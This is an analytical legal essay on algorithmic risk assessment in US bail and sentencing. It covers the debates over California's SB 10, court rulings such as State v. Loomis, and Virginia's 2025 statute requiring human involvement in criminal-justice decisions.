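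In July 2018 more than 100 civil-rights and other organisations issued a shared statement against replacing money bail with risk scores, announced in The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The signatories also set conditions for places that used scores anyway, including that courts should detain nobody without an individual hearing at which the defence could contest the case. A year later 27 researchers signed an open statement that the tools had serious technical flaws. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle write in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* that these flaws undermined the tools' accuracy and their value for reducing jail populations.

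On 7 February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for risk tools, writing that "we were wrong" to have made them part of its programme. Some places that followed its advice had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. The institute had always opposed using scores to decide whom to detain, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring.

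That same month, however, NAPSA (2020), the association of pretrial services agencies, whose members often run these assessments, recommended that justice systems adopt them. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, defended the tools against the organisations that had changed sides. Desmarais works for a firm that tests such tools for local governments, so she knows the evidence well but has a stake in the debate.

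### California's Senate Bill 10

California came closest to using scores to settle cases without a judge. *Senate Bill No. 10*, which the governor signed in August 2018, would have abolished money bail. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have been released within 12 hours without an assessment. Court employees or a local agency would have assessed almost everyone else with a risk tool and gathered their criminal history and other relevant information.

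If the tool rated someone low risk, staff had to release them "without review by the court", unless the law excluded them for another reason, such as a serious violent charge. Staff could not release anyone rated high risk, and each court could make its own rules for people in between. High-risk people would have stayed in jail until a judge took over at arraignment, the first court hearing. The judge would normally have released them. A judge could hold someone until trial only after a hearing with a defence lawyer, and only on clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough.

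Opponents collected enough signatures to suspend the law and put it to a referendum, Proposition 25, in November 2020. In the voter guide, they called the new system "computer-based profiling" that would determine who went free. Supporters answered, "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." That was true of detention until trial, but not of the first day or so of detention. An employee with no power to release a high-risk person would not count as human involvement under the Spanish data-protection authority's test.

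#### Kopp's objection

Quentin Kopp, a retired California judge, warned on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog in February 2018 that technology "cannot replace the depth of judicial knowledge, experience, and expertise", a passage that Huq quotes. In the voter guide, he asked people to imagine a relative in jail "at the mercy of computers", without the choice of bail or "the ability to speak directly to a judge".

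Kopp's claim about expertise depends on how well judges decide, which research can test. His argument about speaking with a judge could still hold if research found that judges decide badly, since a person may want a hearing even from a judge who predicts no better than a machine.

Money bail did not guarantee a conversation with a judge either. A defendant could pay the amount on the county's list and leave before any judge had considered the case. A defendant who could not pay usually waited for arraignment, much as a high-risk defendant would have under Senate Bill 10. The list was itself a mechanical rule, and a crude one, because it set the amount mainly by the crime. For many defendants, the only real loss under the new law would have been the option of paying for release.

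#### The vote

Voters rejected Proposition 25, so the law never took effect. California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25’s Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* (2020) had predicted that the law would increase releases before arraignment. The vote is weak evidence of whether Californians wanted human decisions, because the opposition included civil-rights groups, a county sheriff, crime victims' advocates and the bail industry, which had collected about $560 million in fees in 2018. Most California courts and counties already used risk scores, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, and could keep using them alongside money bail.

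### Which objections call for a human decision

Most opponents' main argument was that the data were biased. If police stop and arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a tool that learns from arrests will overestimate their risk. The NAACP's California branch and the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California both made this argument against Proposition 25. The ACLU branch called the tools "racially and socioeconomically biased", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020). The objection can justify correcting or abandoning a tool, but it is not a reason to prefer a judge, who reads the same arrest record and may add their own prejudices.

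Secrecy is easier to fix. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and that Northpointe told reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Defendants therefore could not check how the company had calculated their scores. A defence lawyer can recalculate every PSA score from the published points. Anyone who objects only to secrecy should therefore accept an open tool, and might prefer it to a judge whose reasons are hard to see.

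Human Rights Watch also objected that the tools take facts about a person out of context and compare the person with others who share them. The 22-year-old who was in hospital gets the same score as one who simply ignored the court. But a judge who thinks young men with pending charges tend to reoffend is also predicting from a group, though less openly. Courts could avoid group prediction altogether only if they stopped detaining people for what they might do. Human Rights Watch went partway toward this by asking lawmakers to require release for most misdemeanours and lower-level felonies.

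The loss of a judge's individual attention is the only objection to risk scores that supports a human decision as such. A judge can ask why a defendant missed a court date, check that he was in the hospital and decide that the absence does not matter, but the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has no factor for an excuse. Kopp made this argument, and Eric Holder, as US attorney general, had similarly warned that scores used in sentencing might undermine "individualized and equal justice".

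Several groups that wanted to abolish the tools also wanted individual hearings, but they did not share Kopp's trust in judges and supported human decisions only under strict rules. Human Rights Watch's *California’s New Money Bail Reform Won’t Actually Reform Unjust System* (2018) called for hearings with defined standards, evidence and "facts considered in context". The organisation also criticised Senate Bill 10 for giving judges almost unlimited power to detain. The Pretrial Justice Institute wanted hearings at which the defence could contest detention, but only for a limited number of serious charges.

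Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, proposed a narrower protection in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. It thought automatic release might be reasonable, but it opposed automatic detention without a prompt individual hearing. Similarly, German law lets software pay an insurance claim in full, but a customer who gets less can ask for a human. The proposal fits the argument about attention, because a released defendant has little need to explain anything to a judge.

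Slobogin takes nearly the opposite view to Kopp, arguing that risk scores cannot achieve their full potential unless judges normally have to endorse them. A judge would still sign the order but would need a reason to depart from the score. If judges' individual attention mostly makes decisions less consistent, his rule would protect defendants better than a right to a human decision.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

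American courts continued to use risk scores after the reversals of 2020. COMPAS's maker still operates, under the name Equivant. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (February 2025) reported a local test of the PSA in South Dakota. The test examined how PSA scores related to missed court dates and new arrests, with separate analyses by race and by gender. Such tests partly address the critics' objections, because a county can find out whether a tool works for its own defendants and change or drop it if it does not.

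New Jersey still relies on the PSA, although Arnold Ventures reports continuing efforts to roll back the state's reform. Since abolishing money bail in September 2023, Illinois has relied mainly on the category of the alleged crime and on court hearings to determine who can be detained, with limited use of risk scores.

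## What American courts and the Constitution require

In *State v. Loomis*, the best-known American ruling on risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how much weight judges may give a score at sentencing. The ruling does not settle whether the Constitution requires a human decision, because a human judge had sentenced Loomis.

### How the judge sentenced Loomis

Wisconsin charged Loomis with five counts as a repeat offender, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges in exchange for prosecutors dropping the other three. The dropped charges were still "read in", which lets a Wisconsin judge consider them. The two convictions carried a maximum of 17 years and six months.

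Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. The judge did not believe him and treated the shooting as an aggravating factor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the judge also reviewed Loomis's criminal record and patchy employment, and faulted him for minimising his part in the crime. The judge cited both the risk scores and Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision when ruling out probation.

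When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, a forensic psychologist testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. He also said the judge did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request, saying that COMPAS had only corroborated the other factors and that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

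### Loomis's three arguments

Loomis argued that due process forbids a sentencing judge to consider COMPAS risk scores at all. He did not object to prisons or probation officers using COMPAS.

Loomis said he could not check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 arrests. He could correct the answers and argue that the scores were wrong.

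This answers only part of the complaint. A defendant who confirms that he has 12 arrests still cannot tell whether they raised his score from six to nine or hardly affected it, so he cannot argue that the formula gives them too much weight. The court acknowledged that the research was mixed. A New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, but a 2007 report for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 California study was more favourable, though the violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Nobody had finished testing COMPAS on Wisconsin offenders.

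Loomis also argued that a score derived from group data could not produce an individualised sentence. The court agreed that this would raise a due-process problem if the score determined the sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision would get a medium or high violence score even without a violent offence. It expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. The court reasoned that a score used as one factor among several gives the judge more information and so helps to individualise the sentence, but this is true only if the judge knows what the score leaves out and can adjust for it.

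Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. He thought the tool might treat being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court accepted either method, because men reoffend more often on average and a tool that ignored this difference would misclassify both men and women. The court also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's gender. Loomis had not invoked equal protection, the separate constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination by the state, so the ruling does not decide whether such a tool violates it.

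### What the court allowed

Under the ruling, a judge may not use a risk score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge also may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Within these limits, a judge may use a score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether supervision would be safe, and set conditions such as drug tests or electronic monitoring.

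The limits are hard to reconcile. For a defendant like Loomis, finding that community supervision would be unsafe is in practice a decision to send him to prison. The most consistent reading is that the score may contribute to both conclusions but may not settle either, so the limits depend almost entirely on what "determinative" means.

The court also required every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment to give the judge five warnings:

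- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies, including ProPublica's, have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
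- COMPAS was meant for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but not how much to discount a score. The third, for example, gives no basis for deciding whether to treat a Black defendant's eight as a seven or a five. There is also reason to doubt that warnings work, since the judge in Loomis's case cited his scores despite the caution in his report. According to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), the law professor Danielle Citron called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted" because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

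Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also thought the court had not understood COMPAS. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

### How to tell whether a score was determinative

A score might be determinative in either of two senses. In the first, the other factors would not have justified the sentence. In the second, the judge would have chosen a different sentence without the score. Suppose the law lets a judge give a burglar either probation or two years in prison. The judge leans slightly towards probation but chooses prison after seeing a risk score of nine, citing the burglary, the burglar's record and the score. The burglary and the record are enough to justify prison, so the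 score was not determinative in the first sense, but it was in the second because the judge would have chosen probation without it.

The requirement of independent support points to the first sense. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on evidence of both kinds when it upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis's lawyer had conceded he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, and the judge had said the scores made no difference.

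Neither the concession nor the judge's statement is strong evidence that the score did not change the decision. The concession shows only that the sentence would have been lawful without the score, which is true of many sentences because judges have wide discretion. The judge made the statement at a hearing on whether to undo the judge's own decision. It may have been sincere, but a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what they would have decided without it.

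Judges can also easily find independent support for a sentence, because COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history. A defendant with a high score will usually have a record that the judge can cite as a separate reason. Loomis's scores partly reflected his criminal history, so considering both meant counting some of the same facts twice.

The burden of proof makes the rule even harder to enforce. In Wisconsin, a defendant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, whereas the Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected Uber to show what its staff had contributed. The defendant usually has only the transcript as evidence, and a judge who followed the score can give the same reasons as one who ignored it, especially if both mention the score last, as confirmation.

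Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. She defined relying as depending on something, and considering as observing it and weighing it with other factors. The distinction is clear in principle, but it does not make the rule easier to enforce because it concerns the judge's state of mind.

Judges could provide better evidence of a score's influence by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the risk assessment, so that any later change would be visible. Researchers could also compare the sentences of similar defendants just above and just below the cut-off for high risk, though that would reveal a general pattern and not what happened in one case. The Wisconsin court required neither. Its rule obliges judges to give reasons and would detect a judge who announced that a score of nine meant prison, but it will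 rarely detect one who defers to the score without saying so.

### Indiana's earlier ruling

Indiana had reached a similar position six years earlier. Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property, admitted to being a habitual offender, and was sentenced to six years, with two suspended. The probation department had given him a high score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk assessment. Another screening tool indicated that he probably had a substance dependence disorder. Unlike the Public Safety Assessment, the LSI-R requires the person administering it to make subjective judgments about matters such as the offender's attitudes and family life.

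In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court held that risk-assessment tools "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. A score may help a judge decide whether to suspend a sentence and how to design probation, but it is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and is not meant to determine the length of a sentence. The rule can also work against defendants with low scores, because a low score does not count as mitigating. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) reports that, on the same day, the court took up the appeal of a man who complained that the trial judge had not counted his relatively low score in his favour.

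| Question | Indiana, 2010 | Wisconsin, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| May a score set the length of a sentence? | No | No |
| May it inform a choice between prison and supervision? | Yes, including whether to suspend a sentence | Yes, if it is not determinative |
| May it inform the conditions of probation? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the report include warnings? | The ruling requires none | Yes, five |
| Should judges use scores? | Yes, where possible | They may |

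The Indiana court also repeated its earlier disapproval of any effort to make a sentence result from "some algorithm", by which it meant a formula based on the number and definition of crimes. It wanted to preserve the discretion that Indiana law gives judges. The remark comes close to endorsing human decisions, but it does not interpret the federal Constitution.

A transcript may reveal little about what a judge meant. According to a footnote in *Malenchik*, the justices could not tell whether the trial judge had said that the tools showed a high risk of reoffending or a need for treatment, because the court reporter had left out some punctuation. They upheld the sentence anyway, because the judge had also stressed Malenchik's criminal record, his dishonesty and his failures on probation.

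### Rulings since Loomis

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. In March 2017 the Court invited the federal government's views, and on 26 June it declined to take the case, which sets no precedent. The government's lawyers had advised against hearing it. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), they thought risk assessments raised "novel constitutional questions" that might deserve attention in a future case. But Wisconsin had approved only narrow uses of the assessments, and its courts had found that Loomis would have received the same sentence without one.

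A Kansas defendant did better that same month, in a case where the score had legal force. A Kansas statute let a judge assign someone on probation to community corrections, instead of ordinary supervision by court officers, only if the LSI-R rated the person at moderate risk or above. John Walls, who had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, was rated high-risk. He objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, but the trial court gave his lawyer only the cover page of the assessment.

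In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence, holding that due process entitled him to the whole assessment, including the questions, his answers and the points for each. That is more than Loomis received, although the ruling excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. The ruling gave Walls access to information but no right to have a person decide. The court did not object to the score's legal force, even though the statute meant that a low score would have kept Walls out of the stricter programme whatever the judge thought of him.

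Iowa's courts have avoided the constitutional question. The Iowa Supreme Court (2018) declined to rule on due-process challenges to the state's risk tool in three cases because the defendants had not objected at sentencing, as the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) explains. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) rejected another challenge for the same reason and added that state law allows judges to consider risk assessments as "pertinent information".

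In *People of Michigan v. Jose Humberto Canedo* (2021), Justice Megan Cavanagh questioned what it means for a prediction about one person to be accurate, and how anyone could challenge it without knowing the formula. She still agreed with the Michigan Supreme Court's decision not to hear the appeal, because the defendant had not fully raised these issues. Her question about accuracy goes beyond Loomis's complaint about secrecy. If a tool estimates that 70% of people like the defendant will reoffend and the defendant does not, the estimate may still have been correct.

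More recently, the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld the sentence of Ryan Allen, who complained that his risk assessment counted his unemployment before prison even though he now had a prison job. A judge can take such a change into account even if the assessment does not. The court held that the trial judge had properly exercised discretion in considering the assessment.

### Why Loomis does not settle bail

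Huq overstates the *Loomis* ruling in writing that it "precludes full automation of bail determinations" and so requires a human judge to take part. Loomis challenged only the use of risk scores at sentencing, and the court confined its analysis to that. It relied on the rights to accurate information at sentencing and to an individualised sentence, and noted that due process requires different procedures for different decisions. According to the US Department of Justice, the trial judge had contrasted the case with bail decisions, where risk assessments might carry substantial weight.

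People awaiting trial have not been convicted, so one can argue by analogy that they deserve at least as much protection. But a court would have to accept that argument, and it would probably start from the law on pretrial detention. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants before trial. The Court pointed to the law's safeguards, including a hearing, a defence lawyer and written reasons, but did not say which of them a legislature could remove. Automatic release would be easier to defend than automatic detention, since a person whom software frees without conditions loses no liberty. A state can also specify in a statute that judges must make these decisions, as Virginia has.

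Even for sentencing, the determinative-factor rule leaves open who must weigh the factors. A program that combined a COMPAS score with the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record would not necessarily treat the score as determinative. The Wisconsin Supreme Court plainly assumed that a judge would weigh the factors and give reasons, but it never had to explain why due process might require a person to do this.

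### The right to a jury

The strongest textual support for a human decision is the Sixth Amendment's guarantee of a jury in criminal trials. If a defendant objects, software could not replace the jury in deciding guilt. Huq argues convincingly that a machine cannot fill a role that even a judge may not fill.

The right to a jury extends only partly to sentencing. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a man who had fired shots into a Black family's home faced at most ten years for a firearms offence. The judge found that he had acted out of racial bias and sentenced him to 12 years. The US Supreme Court ruled that a jury must find any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises a sentence above the legal maximum. *United States v. Booker* (2005) applied this principle to the federal sentencing guidelines, which were then binding. To fix the violation, the court made the guidelines advisory,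 so judges could still find facts and use them when choosing a sentence.

A legislature therefore probably could not add five years to the maximum sentence for anyone whom software rated high-risk, unless a jury found the necessary facts. But Loomis's combined terms of confinement and supervision came to 11 years, below his maximum of 17 and a half, so *Apprendi* would not have helped him. To cover his case, a court would have to extend the jury right to sentencing choices within the legal range, which judges now make. Covering bail would require an even larger extension, because juries do not decide it.

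A more basic objection is that the jury right divides power between citizens and officials, so a human decision by the wrong person does not satisfy it. The sentence in *Apprendi* was unconstitutional even though a human judge imposed it. Defendants can also waive the right, and most do so by pleading guilty.

This does not fully answer the argument. Huq notes that American law originally expected jurors to exercise their own judgment, and a jury can still acquit someone the evidence shows is guilty. That power is hard to explain as a matter of form alone. It suggests that the Constitution values human judgment in deciding guilt, but gives little reason to think that it requires human judgment in every later decision.

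### Due process as a hearing

Due process is usually understood to require notice and "some kind of hearing", the title of a 1975 article by Judge Henry Friendly. Huq finds it hard to make sense of a hearing in which no person listens to or reads the arguments. If he is right, due process could require a human in far more cases than the jury right does, including decisions about bail and public benefits.

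Existing cases, such as *Gardner* and *Walls*, support a right to see the evidence and respond to it. They do not establish that the decision-maker must be human, though the courts generally assumed it. A hearing need not be oral either. Friendly thought written submissions could sometimes be enough, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the US Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits without an oral hearing beforehand.

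*Mathews* also set out the test courts usually use to decide how much procedure is due. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Under this test, the case for human review depends on its preventing mistakes. If reviewers corrected 50 of every 1,000 automated refusals of benefits and introduced ten new errors, the case for requiring them would be good. If they introduced more errors than they corrected, that would count against requiring them.

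A court would therefore have to hold that being heard by a person matters regardless of whether it makes decisions more accurate. Huq's point about hearings was stronger against the scoring tools of 2020, because most of them could not take an excuse into account. It is weaker against software that can read a written argument and respond to it. A defender of the right can still say that processing an argument is not the same as hearing it, but that claim needs a theory of what a hearing is for, and the existing cases do not provide one.

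### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment also entitles a criminal defendant to confront the witnesses against him. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not rely on laboratory certificates alone to prove that a substance was cocaine, and that the analysts had to be available for questioning. By analogy, a defendant might demand to question whoever is responsible for a risk score.

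To challenge a score like Loomis's under the right to confront witnesses, a defendant would have to overcome two obstacles. Courts generally do not apply this right at sentencing, where judges have long been free to consider information from people who never testify. Several federal appeals courts have also held that machine-generated data are not statements by a witness.

Even then, the defendant would not have won a human decision, because the right concerns the evidence rather than who evaluates it. The defence might be able to question Northpointe's programmers or inspect their formula, but the court could then use the score much as before. Huq therefore claims only that the right might make automated decisions harder to adopt.

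### Why the question remains open

In 2020 Huq knew of no direct challenge to algorithmic tools on jury or due-process grounds. He suggested this was because the tools had supported human decision-makers without formally replacing them. Loomis already had a human judge, and he wanted that judge to ignore the score. The later appeals in Kansas, Iowa and Michigan also concerned sentences that judges had imposed.

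The ordinary rules of litigation make a clear test less likely. Defendants who do not object at sentencing usually lose the chance to raise the issue on appeal, as the Iowa cases show, and courts prefer to rule on narrow grounds when they can. If the sentencing judge says that the score changed nothing, an appeal court can rule on that ground. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) framed Loomis's case this way, presenting the question as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. When a score automatically leads to a favourable result, such as release or lighter supervision, the person scored has no reason to sue.

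A direct test of whether the Constitution requires a human decision would need a defendant whom the state detained or punished based on a computed result that no official could depart from, and who objected from the start. States can avoid creating such a case by having a judge sign the order.

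## American statutes that require a human decision-maker

Since 1 July 2025, Virginia law has required a human to take part in decisions at almost every stage of a criminal case, from pretrial detention to parole. Because the requirement is statutory, a later legislature can repeal it. Courts have not had to decide whether the Constitution requires the same.

### What Virginia's law requires

Section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), is two short paragraphs long. It covers eight kinds of decision about "criminal offenders": pretrial detention or release, prosecution, adjudication (which includes deciding guilt), sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation.

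The judicial officer or other person responsible for each of these decisions must make it, and every one of them requires "the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can also contest an official's use of what an AI-based tool recommends or predicts, on whatever grounds the law permits.

The list covers much more than the bail and sentencing scores at the centre of most American disputes. The law also bars prosecutors from letting software alone choose which shoplifters to charge, and prisons from letting software alone choose who enters drug treatment. But the list leaves out policing. Software can still decide which streets officers patrol, because that is not a decision about prosecuting or punishing anyone.

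The law's scope is also unclear in some cases, because it covers every decision "related to" these subjects and does not define a decision. For example, a prison computer might calculate a release date from the length of a sentence and the credits a prisoner has earned. That could count as a decision, which would require a human, or as mere arithmetic.

The statute defines a tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. This covers COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, even though a clerk could calculate the latter's score on paper. Only the rule about challenges mentions tools, so the other two rules apply to every decision on the list, whatever technology the official used.

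As written, the law assigns decisions to particular officials and bans anyone from leaving them to a machine, even if a defendant would rather have the machine's decision than the judge's. It also applies to favourable decisions, so a jail could not let software release low-risk people overnight unless an official took part.

### How the wording changed

The bill was stricter when Delegate Cliff Hayes filed it on 3 January 2025. That version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a "qualified human decision maker" to review and approve every recommendation or prediction before anyone used it to make or inform a final decision. No decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole could rely solely on a tool without documented human oversight. The record had to contain the tool's output and the human's reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting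 it.

Two weeks later a House committee proposed a looser substitute for the bill. It barred using a tool's output as "the sole basis" for a decision but allowed the output to inform a human's decision. The committee dropped both the approval step and the record. It added prosecution and rehabilitation to the list of decisions but left out sentencing, perhaps by oversight. The House passed this version 97–0 on 23 January, according to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service.

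A Senate committee rewrote the bill again on 12 February. Its substitute restored sentencing to the bill and gave each decision to the official responsible for it. That official could not decide "solely on the basis of" a tool's output, and defendants could challenge the tool as well as its output. Both chambers approved this text within a week. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025) still contained the word "solely" when it went to Governor Glenn Youngkin on 5 March.

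Governor Youngkin returned HB 1642 with amendments on 24 March. LegiPlex's *Virginia House Bill HB1642 Compare Versions* shows two substantive changes. The amendments replaced the ban on deciding solely on a tool's output with a requirement of human involvement, and they removed the mention of the tool from the clause on challenges. On 2 April the House accepted the amendments 96–0 and the Senate 40–0, and the bill became the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025).

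The bill that reached Virginia's governor already required an official to make the decision and not to rely on a tool alone. His amendment removed the second requirement, yet people who followed the bill described the amendment as a gain for human oversight. The National Court Reporters Association had lobbied his office, and its magazine reported that he had recommended "requiring human oversight of AI in justice processes" (The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*).

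Legislators may not have noticed that the governor had deleted the ban on sole reliance. The summary that staff prepared for them, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), describes him as adding "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker" and does not mention the deletion. The House then approved the change in a block vote. Members could have compared the texts themselves, but there is little sign that they meant to loosen the bill.

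### A judge who signs everything

Suppose a tool recommends detention or release for 200 defendants, and a judge signs all 200 orders without opening a file. The four versions of the bill treat this judge differently.

| Version | Main requirement | Do the 200 signatures break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes's bill, 3 January | A qualified human approves each output and records why | Yes, unless someone has reviewed each output and recorded reasons |
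| House substitute, 17 January | A human decides, and the output is not the sole basis | Yes, but this is hard to prove |
| Senate substitute, 12 February | The responsible official decides, and not solely on the output | Yes, but this is hard to prove |
| Enacted text, 2 April | The responsible official decides, with human involvement | Probably not |

Hayes's version would not have stopped an official determined to approve assessments without scrutiny. A judge could have written "I agree with the assessment" 200 times. The reviewer did not have to be the judge, so a pretrial officer might have approved the outputs and passed them on for signature. But Hayes's version was the only one of the four that would have created a record of how officials used the tools. A defence lawyer could then have shown an appeal court the 200 identical statements, evidence of a kind Loomis did not have.

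The judge clearly violates the two versions that ban sole reliance, because only the output supports the orders. European regulators read "solely" in Article 22 similarly. But a judge who glances at the charge sheet before signing can say that the charge was a second basis for the decision. The ban would also have been weaker than the rule in *Loomis*, under which a score may not be determinative. A Virginia judge could have used the score to decide an evenly balanced case, as long as some other fact supported the same result.

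Virginia's enacted text does not limit how much weight an official gives a tool, and signing a decision is involvement in the ordinary sense of the word. Virginia law might therefore allow a scheme like California's Senate Bill 10, which would have made staff follow a tool's rating in many cases, if a statute made those staff responsible for the decision.

A defendant could still argue that a judge who signs 200 unread orders has not *made* 200 decisions, as the first rule requires. The structure of the law gives this argument some support. If a bare signature is enough to make a decision, the second rule seems to add nothing, because every judge is human, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a sentence without effect. The description of the amendment as clarifying also supports the argument, since it suggests that legislators thought they were keeping the protection they had already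 approved.

The prosecution has good answers. In law, a "person" can be a company, such as a private firm that supervises people on probation, and the second rule may only ensure that a human at the firm takes part. More importantly, both chambers had before them a ban on sole reliance and enacted a text without it. A court could rule for either side, but the deletion is probably stronger evidence than a staff summary.

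The law plainly forbids a system in which no human acts, such as software that automatically revokes probation when someone misses an appointment. The ban is worth having before such systems arrive, but it does little about the tools courts have used so far, which advise a human.

It also does little to address the fear of one of its supporters, Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in the Senate. He compared the danger to the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. WMRA (2025), a public radio station, reported that he worried about officials who act on predictions, "not what the person actually did". A judge who jails someone largely because of a prediction complies with the law. Even the stricter drafts would have allowed this, as long as the prediction was not the only ground or a human had approved it and recorded why.

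### Challenges without a remedy

The law does not define involvement, and it provides no remedy of its own. It does not require an appeal court to set aside a sentence that a machine in effect imposed. The law firm Orrick, which tracks state AI laws, lists no penalty for breaking it. Virginia protects consumers better in this respect. Since 2023, consumers there have had a right to opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions about loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. A company that violates the law granting this right risks a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

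In the same session, the legislature also passed House Bill 2094, which covered high-risk AI systems and set civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Youngkin vetoed that bill, writing that existing guardrails could address the concerns behind it, but the criminal-justice bill, which had no penalties, became law.

Defendants therefore depend on the ordinary rules of criminal procedure. The clause on challenges preserves the objections those rules already allow but does not create new ones. It may still be useful, because a prosecutor cannot argue that the legislature meant to put AI recommendations beyond dispute. The governor's deletion of challenges to the tool itself probably matters little, because a defendant who objects that nobody has tested a tool on Virginians is also objecting to the use of its prediction. It might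 matter to someone who wants a court to exclude a tool altogether before it has produced a score.

The larger obstacle is that the law does not require anyone to tell defendants that an official consulted a tool, or how the tool works. A defendant who finds out and objects must show that the judge was not really involved, even though the judge's signature suggests otherwise.

### Other criminal-justice laws

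In 2019, Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically promoting transparency in pretrial risk assessment, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026), lets the public inspect, audit and test all the documents and data that a tool's makers used to build or validate it. If a court considers a score, the defendant may review all the calculations and data behind it. Builders and users of a tool cannot invoke trade secrecy to keep the development and validation material out of a criminal or civil case, according to the text in PocketLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* (2019).

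An Idaho defendant can therefore find out how much old arrests raised their score, which Loomis could not. The law also covers simple point tables, because its definition includes assessments "based on a grid or schedule" (FindLaw, *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, 2024). But it applies only to bail and conditions of release, so it would not have helped Loomis at sentencing, and it does not require a human to make the decision. Idaho's law is still likely to be more useful than Virginia's to a defendant whose score rests on a mistake, because it provides the evidence needed to persuade whoever decides.

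Other states leave the decision to the judge by making pretrial risk scores advisory. New Jersey's bail statute requires judges to consider the risk assessment but lets them depart from its recommendation if they explain why in the release order. This gives judges an incentive to follow the recommendation, because they then have less to write. Hayes's first draft would have removed that incentive by requiring reasons whether or not the judge followed the recommendation. Illinois requires courts that use a risk-assessment tool to give the defence its scoring system, and lets the defendant contest the tool's validity.

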